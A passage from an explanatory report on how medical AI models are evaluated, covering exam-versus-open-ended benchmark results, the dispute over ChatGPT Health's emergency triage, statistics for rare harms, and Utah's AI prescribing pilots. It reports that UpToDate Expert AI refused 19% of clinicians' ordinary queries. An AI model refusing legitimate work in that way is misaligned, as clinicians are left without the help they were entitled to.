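Exam scores have a correlation of 1 with scores on both tasks, because every two-point rise on the exam goes with a five-point rise on each task. A hospital that only wanted the best of the three models could choose model C from its exam score alone. But the hospital could not tell from that score that 60% of model C's summaries would be unacceptable, because a correlation does not depend on how high the scores are.

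From these results, the hospital could estimate how a fourth model would do. If that model scored 96% on the exam, the same pattern would give 45% for summaries. But the hospital would first have to run the open-ended test on the earlier models, and the estimate would hold only if the pattern continued.

Even a good task score measures only the model's output, not what people do with it. In the Oxford trial, MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people using the models handled the matching scenarios.

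### The same questions with and without answer options

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of exam-style tests. The researchers used the discharge summaries of 967 patients from a Boston hospital to build sequences of questions that a clinician might ask when reading a patient's file. A sequence might start with the symptoms that led to admission and go on to the test results. Each question has five options and a follow-up about which sections of the file support the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, and 12 medical experts checked them.

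For 200 of the patients, the researchers also removed the options and had the models answer in free text. GPT-5.4 then marked each answer against the reference. Across 23 models, accuracy in the two formats had a correlation of 0.948. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.879.

So removing the options made little difference to which models did well. But both formats used the same questions and records, so the result applies only to the answer format. It doesn't show that a licensing exam can predict the quality of a discharge summary. Scores on the multiple-choice version also ranged from 43% to 98%, a spread so wide that the correlation would be high even if the order of the top few models were random.

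The benchmark also shows how much a score can fall when the task becomes more demanding. All the results below are from the multiple-choice version:

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the file answered correctly | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Supporting sections identified correctly | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| Patients with every question about the file correct | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| Patients with every answer and every supporting section correct | 38.5% | 52.1% |

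GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead in the first row and almost 14 points behind in the last. Its score falls from 98% to 38% because each patient has about eight questions and as many follow-ups, and a small error rate on each adds up; free text plays no part in the drop. The last row is closer than the first to the situation of a clinician who relies on a model to go through a whole file.

### Exam scores and clinicians' ratings

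A broader comparison used an exam, a rubric benchmark and real questions from clinicians. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, gave 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts to three general models and two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They then took 100 queries that staff at NYU Langone Health had typed into the hospital's own GPT-based assistant, and added Google's AI Overview to the comparison. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them:

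| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The three general models had also scored higher than the clinical products on MedQA and HealthBench, so the benchmarks ranked the two groups correctly in this one comparison. All 12 clinicians agreed with that order. Within each group, the differences in rating were not significant, so the study provides little evidence about whether an exam can rank similar models.

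The ratings also gave information that an exam score could not. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, averaging 2.84, which the researchers took as a sign that its problem was communication, not knowledge. No system gave significantly more harmful or hallucinated answers than the others, although 100 queries are too few to detect a difference in rare errors.

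*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both vendors objected. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing that the general models had probably been trained on the public benchmark questions. It also argued that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had once asked the company for access to its system for a product of their own. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests according to the journal's rules.

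The point about training data is a fair criticism of the MedQA and HealthBench results, but not of the results from the 100 hospital queries, which were never public and produced the same two groups. UpToDate's objection is harder to dismiss. It said the sample was small, that others could not reproduce it and that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers released their rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set. Individual ratings also agreed poorly, at 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though most differed by no more than one point.

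The setting may have helped the general models too. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that a holistic rating favours them because they are more fluent and conversational. The queries also came from people who had chosen to ask a general chatbot, and clinicians may ask a reference product different questions.

A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. In NOHARM, where MedQA scores did not correlate significantly with safety, systems that search medical sources also did better than general models. The ranking on open-ended questions therefore depends on the questions and on what the raters look for, so no single exam could predict all of these rankings.

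### Choosing among strong models

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 19 tests with checkable answers, most of them multiple-choice. They then gave 12 of the better models a set of open-ended tasks, which other language models marked. Ten of the 12 have published overall scores on both parts:

| Model | Rank on checkable tests | Rank on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
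| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 9 | 10 |
| Baichuan M2 | 10 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.24. With ten models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. Still, the model that did best on the checkable tests was one of the weaker models for open-ended work.

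The results probably differ from those of EHRNote-ChatQA partly because *Medmarks* used different questions for its two parts and tested only fairly strong models on the open-ended part. The marking may also have contributed, since OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on nearly every open-ended task and OpenAI's models took three of the top four places. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the second judge on many of the tasks, so bias towards a judge's own model family is unlikely to explain why Gemini 3 Pro did so badly.

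Comparing a general model with a version given extra medical training provides another check, because the two are otherwise mostly the same. Google made MedGemma by training its general model Gemma 3 further on medical material. In *Medmarks*, this raised the 27-billion-parameter version's average win rate against other models on the checkable tests from 0.461 to 0.502. But on the patient files in EHRNote-ChatQA, the medical version answered 88.1% of the questions correctly and the general version 89.9%. The smaller versions showed the same pattern, with a wider gap on the patient files.

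The opposite can also happen. Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model built on Qwen3 235B, scored 0.598 on the checkable tests, slightly below Qwen3's 0.603, but 0.568 on the open-ended tasks, clearly above Qwen3's 0.516. A developer who looked only at the checkable tests would have concluded that the medical training had failed.

### How far the scores fall

A model's score on one medical exam is a poor guide to how high it will score even on another. The models in *Medmarks* averaged 78% on MedQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA, a harder test of specialist reasoning. Saying that a model "passes medical exams" therefore means little without naming the exam.

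Language models score lower on assessments based on practice than on tests of knowledge, but the size of the gap depends on the tasks. In the peer review file for a study of ChatGPT Health, the researchers cite a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points, with scores of 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on assessments based on practice. They calculate that gap using only the lowest practice score, 45%. With the highest, 69%, the gap would be 15 to 21 points.

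*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, which tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday documentation.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

An exam format can also make a model look worse than it is. This possibility is central to a dispute over the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that figure in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, after testing the product from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch.

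The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. Every prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, give a short explanation and then choose one letter:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
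- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

The 51.6% is based on 64 answers about two illnesses. After a reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four more:

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
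| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 128 | 0 |

The rate over all six illnesses is 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 versions barely affected most answers, so the 960 tests were not really separate.

The asthma result is still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in the version with test results, the blood carbon dioxide level suggested that the lungs were starting to fail. ChatGPT Health repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health's own explanation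 had identified early signs of respiratory failure.

**The reply.** Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argued that the forced letter had caused much of the problem. They gave five models an asthma case 25 times with the letters and 25 times without, keeping the clinical content the same:

| Correct answers out of 25 | One letter | Free text |
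|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

Three of the models were nearly always wrong in one format and always right in the other. The lettered options may be part of the reason, since they include nothing between seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department now. A model could not recommend same-day care by choosing a letter, except by sending the patient to the emergency department.

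Asthma was an extreme case, however. Over all 17 scenarios in the reply, accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the models answered ordinary patient messages in free text. The wording of the message and the instructions also differed between the two formats, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to the answer letters alone.

Language models wrote the study's scenarios under the direction of one of the researchers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the free-text answers, although both were also among the models tested, and no clinician checked their verdicts. The two judges agreed closely, but both could tend to interpret "get seen today" as a recommendation for emergency care.

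The researchers also could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They tested GPT-5.2 and other models directly instead. Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists the model behind ChatGPT Health as a version of GPT-5 mini, so the product may have been weaker than the models tested in the reply.

The results from the original prompts are the hardest to reconcile with the reply. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran 16 versions of the original asthma prompt, with the letters, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time and Claude Opus 4.6 only seven times. Their own asthma case showed the reverse pattern. For diabetic ketoacidosis, GPT-5.2 scored 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored nine. Removing the exam instructions from the original prompts helped some models and hurt others.

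A later version of the reply covers all 60 original vignettes. On these, free-text answers did not improve results, and the best results came from a patient-style message with a forced answer. The researchers therefore changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability".

The reply therefore shows that a letter format can turn good advice into a wrong answer, but not that it did so in ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health wrote its explanation before it chose a letter, and in the asthma case the published explanations were reassuring too. The objection also doesn't apply to another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings, which concerns a crisis support banner that is separate from the letter. For a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 runs without test results and in none of the 16 with them.

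The two groups also disagree about how ChatGPT Health would perform with real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were clear and complete, so it is unlikely to do better with the messages people send. Fraile Navarro and colleagues respond that real patients leave out and misdescribe symptoms, but that a chatbot can ask about them, so it could do better or worse than it did with the vignettes. Neither the Oxford trial nor SymptomAI tested ChatGPT Health, but the Oxford trial supports the concern about missing information, and SymptomAI's better results with interviews suggest that asking questions can recover some of it.

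### Why exam results may not carry over

**Exam questions supply facts that someone has already chosen.** Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each scenario twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as vital signs and blood results. In the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right 77.9% of the time with the added findings and 54.6% without them. For problems that patients could safely watch at home, it was right 65.6% of the time with the findings and 4.7% without them.

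Examiners usually include such findings so that a question has one answer. An exam question would mention the three pillows that the heart failure patient left out of her message.

The options in a multiple-choice question can act as clues. A model that would not think of ibuprofen as a cause of a patient's swelling might still pick it from a list of four medicines. Changing the list is one way to test how much a model depends on it. Warner and colleagues shuffled the options in nearly all their multiple-choice tests. Shuffling should not affect a model that knows the answer.

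On M-ARC, a small test, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 percentage points when the order changed, but by only two when the researchers repeated the same order. For GPT-5.1, the differences were five and three points, so most of its variation was random. On MedBullets, another test, adding a wrong fifth option lowered the scores of many models, especially smaller ones.

These experiments show that some correct answers are fragile, but they can't show how many correct answers a model would lose without answer options. Measuring that requires a free-text version of the same questions. The asthma case shows that options don't always help.

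MedQA has been public since 2020, so its questions may have been in a model's training data. A model that memorised the answers would score higher on the exam but might not be able to use the facts in other tasks.

Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, studied a similar problem by teaching models the results of recent cancer trials. Each result was a comparison, such as one drug combination being inferior to another for colon cancer. They then tested whether the models could use it in different ways. These are the average gains from further training, the most successful family of methods overall:

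| Test of the new fact | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The original closed question | +49 |
| The same question in other words | +36 |
| The same comparison with the treatments reversed | +19 |
| An open-ended treatment recommendation | about 0 |

The models could answer the question they had trained on, but their treatment advice did not improve. When the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt, scores rose on every kind of task, so the open-ended questions were not simply too hard. The experiment used small models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer new facts better. It also taught the models real findings rather than leaked exam answers. Still, it shows that a model can improve greatly on closed questions without giving patients better advice.

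A multiple-choice exam normally ends each case after one answer, so it doesn't test the questions a model asks or how it performs after a mistake. In EHRNote-ChatQA, models answered 83.3% of questions correctly after getting the previous one right, and 74.9% after getting it wrong. Some of that gap probably reflects harder patient files, which produce several wrong answers in a row. But Kim and colleagues also designed the wrong options so that one mistake could lead to another, as it can in a real conversation. EHRNote-ChatQA still supplies every question, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide what to ask.

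**Exams don't penalize omissions.** Suppose the question is which drug the heart failure patient should start, and the correct answer is dapagliflozin. A model that picks it gets full marks, whether or not it would also have recommended repeating her potassium test.

Omissions were the main fault in both NOHARM and the studies of discharge summaries. A multiple-choice exam can include a question about a potassium test, but the question itself is a cue that the test might matter. To find out whether a model would include the test unprompted, an evaluator has to let the model write the plan.

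## What evidence would justify putting such a tool into use?

A hospital or regulator needs evidence that a tool does more good than harm in the setting where people will use it. How much evidence they need depends on how serious a mistake could be and whether anyone checks the output before it reaches a patient. Developers usually gather the evidence in stages, starting with tests that put nobody at risk.

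### The stages of testing

McKinney and colleagues describe a hierarchy that runs from tests on old records, through silent running, to randomised comparison with routine care. Supervised use fits between the silent and randomised stages, and monitoring continues after release.

The evidence would start with tests on the records of patients who have already gone home, as in the San Francisco and London studies. The hospital can repeat these tests cheaply whenever the model changes. But the records can't show what doctors would do with the drafts, or how well the tool works when many of the notes arrive late. If the tool recommends treatment, they also can't show how a patient would have fared on a different plan.

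In silent running, the tool processes live records alongside normal care, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. This exposes practical faults such as missing notes, outages and slow responses, which McKinney and colleagues note can vary with the time of day. The Boston clinic study tested AMIE's management plans this way. Silent running can't show whether clinicians would follow good advice or catch bad advice. It also can't be used for a chatbot that interviews patients, because patients have to answer its questions.

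In supervised use, as in Stanford's discharge pilot, the tool's output can affect care only after a clinician has checked it. This stage shows how often staff use the tool and how long checking takes. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether patients do better than they would have without the tool. A low rate of harm may also be due to the clinicians' checks, in which case it doesn't justify removing those checks.

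A randomised trial provides the missing control group. Researchers often assign whole clinics or clinicians, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool, because a doctor who learns from it to order follow-up blood tests may start ordering them for control patients too. McKinney and colleagues describe a trade-off in what to measure. Omissions per summary are easy to attribute to the tool, while deaths matter far more but have many other causes. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, for instance, the notes improved but treatment failure did not change significantly. A trial's result applies most directly to the staff, sites and model it included.

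Monitoring after release can cover many more patients than a trial, so it has the best chance of catching very rare harms or a decline in performance after a software update. It usually has no control group, and it often depends on someone reporting a problem. If a summary leaves out the heart failure patient's blood test and she collapses at home three weeks later, her family may never connect the collapse to the omission. A hospital can find some of these unreported errors by checking a random sample of outputs.

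### Choices that decide whether a result can be trusted

At any stage, the researchers should take consecutive cases, meaning every eligible patient in order. If they pick the cases themselves, they may favour clear-cut ones over the ambiguous illnesses that doctors see every day. Exclusions need the same scrutiny because they can also remove the difficult cases.

The model should receive only what was known at the time. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model meant to identify sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the input mentions antibiotics that doctors have already started, the model can infer sepsis from the treatment. Similarly, a model explaining the heart failure patient's swelling shouldn't see a later note saying that the hospital stopped her ibuprofen.

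A company may update a model while a study is running, so McKinney and colleagues advise locking one version. They also suggest starting a fresh session for each case, because earlier cases can influence later answers.

Even a locked model can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose the tool omits the potassium test from one in five drafts it writes from the same notes. A single run would miss this fault 80% of the time, while five runs would reveal it 67% of the time. Researchers can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, but the results apply to the live product only if the hospital uses the same setting.

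A tool can work well on average but badly for some groups of patients. McKinney and colleagues recommend separate results by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, with the groups chosen before the study begins. Choosing them in advance helps guard against false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is 64%. Results from a second hospital also help, because the developer may have tuned the tool to the first hospital's notes.

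### How many cases does a rare harm need?

A study that finds no serious harm has not shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is:

chance of no events = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Researchers conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so about 3% is the highest error rate that is still plausible after 100 cases without an error. For larger studies, this upper limit is close to 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases, which statisticians call the rule of three.

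| Cases with no harm seen | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. In a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year, that rate would mean 20 people seriously harmed each year. If the study finds any harmful cases, it needs more patients to support the same limit, about 4,700 for one case and about 6,300 for two.

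These figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful output. In the simulation with drafted replies to patients, physicians caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. At that rate, finding no harmful outputs in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 9%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 9,000 cases. The figures also assume that the cases are independent. Sixteen versions of one vignette, or nightly drafts for the same patient, add much less information than the same number of cases from different patients.

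A study of 3,000 patients can still be too small to rule out harm in a subgroup. If 5% of the patients are over 90, the study has only 150 of them, and even if it finds no harm in that group, their rate of harm could still be 2%.

Showing that a tool *reduces* a rare harm takes far more patients. Suppose 2 in 1,000 patients come to serious harm in ordinary care and the tool halves that. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 23,500 patients in each group. Assigning clinicians instead of patients to the two groups raises the number further, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01 between their results, the trial would need almost twice as many patients.

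Most studies count errors that could cause harm because these are much more common than injuries. A few hundred summaries are enough to estimate how often a tool omits a necessary blood test. Someone then has to judge how often that omission would injure a patient, and clinicians' ratings of this tend to differ.

### How old are the models in published trials?

Few published studies have reached the later stages. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 PubMed records on language models in healthcare from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, including 208 observational studies and 84 randomised trials. The records include reviews and commentaries, so the share would be somewhat higher among studies that tested a model.

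Nine of the 835 records on medical question answering had one of the stronger designs, as did seven of the 678 on agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps themselves.

The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with three months for preprints. Among the 58 randomised trials that named a model, half gave no version or other detail identifying exactly what they had tested. Of the studies that simply compared models, 83% gave such details.

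Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute randomised trials' lag behind current models to the choice of model rather than to the one to two years a trial takes from design to publication. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

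This explanation is weaker than it looks. The researchers classed a model family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024. A trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5, then widely used, and was published in 2025 would therefore count as having chosen a discontinued model, even though the model only became old because the trial was slow. For families still under development, the researchers used the release date of the newest version available at publication, regardless of which version the trial tested, which hides much of the delay they were looking for. The comparison also includes only 22 randomised trials, and the researchers accept that it doesn't rule out an effect of slow research. Slow research and the choice of discontinued models probably both contribute.

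Another limit is that the map covers only PubMed, which indexes computer science conferences poorly. The researchers also looked for model names and versions only in titles and abstracts, so a trial that gave the version only in its methods section would count as not giving one. The true share of trials with an unidentifiable model is therefore probably below half.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that a newer model can replace the original. A trial can allow this and still lock the version if the researchers specify in advance in the protocol when a replacement may happen and report each version's results separately. Each version is then tested on fewer patients, which makes rare harms even harder to detect.

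### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

Many journals now require researchers to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper must describe. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models, with different items for different designs and tasks. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and CONSORT-AI covers trials of AI. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that all three require researchers to identify the model. They want journals to enforce this when a paper is submitted, requiring at least the version, date of access and output settings. These details let a hospital judge whether a result applies to the product it is being offered, but a study can report everything on the checklist and still be small or make an unfair comparison.

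On 18 August 2026, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), issued a paper seeking views on how to assess the risk of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper sets no new requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two main considerations as how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. On that basis, software that changed the heart failure patient's spironolactone by itself should need much stronger evidence than software that suggested the change to her specialist.

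The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the two-part approach but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. These groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is true of the model itself, but a developer can't know how complete a particular hospital's notes are or how carefully its doctors check drafts.

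Some states have adopted regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI argues that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah's sandbox includes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is open to adults and ends on 5 October 2027. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from preapproved skin treatments. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne.

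Physicians' oversight loosens in three stages, according to the company's plan in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
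| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages differently, with one physician in the first, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The number of physicians matters because if each independently caught a third of the errors, two would together catch 56%.

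The targets give only limited reassurance. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would have a 61% chance of causing no such harm in 100 patients, and an 8% chance in 500. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, so an absence of harm is weak evidence that the system would be safe without their review.

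In the third stage, the monthly sample has a one in ten chance of including any particular faulty prescription. If there were ten faulty prescriptions, the sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one. This may be enough for acne creams, since the company chose acne partly because treating it is low-risk, but the same stages would be far too short for a drug like spironolactone.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two clinicians agree with each other. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies send the state safety data every month and are expected to publish quarterly reports comparing how often the AI and human reviewers disagree with how often humans disagree among themselves. The state has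 also brought in third-party evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how much an agreement rate depends on who reviews the decisions. In the pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. In early results covered by ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with 91% of its decisions to renew, and the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Only the second figure would meet a 95% target like Nolla Health's.

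The system referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, for instance because a laboratory test was missing, and reviewers considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. Unnecessary referrals take time but are safer than unsuitable renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were the company's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

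The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it about the refill pilot. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Nolla Health worked with the board before launching its pilot, and practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm caused by the system's outputs. But Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the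 first patient used it.
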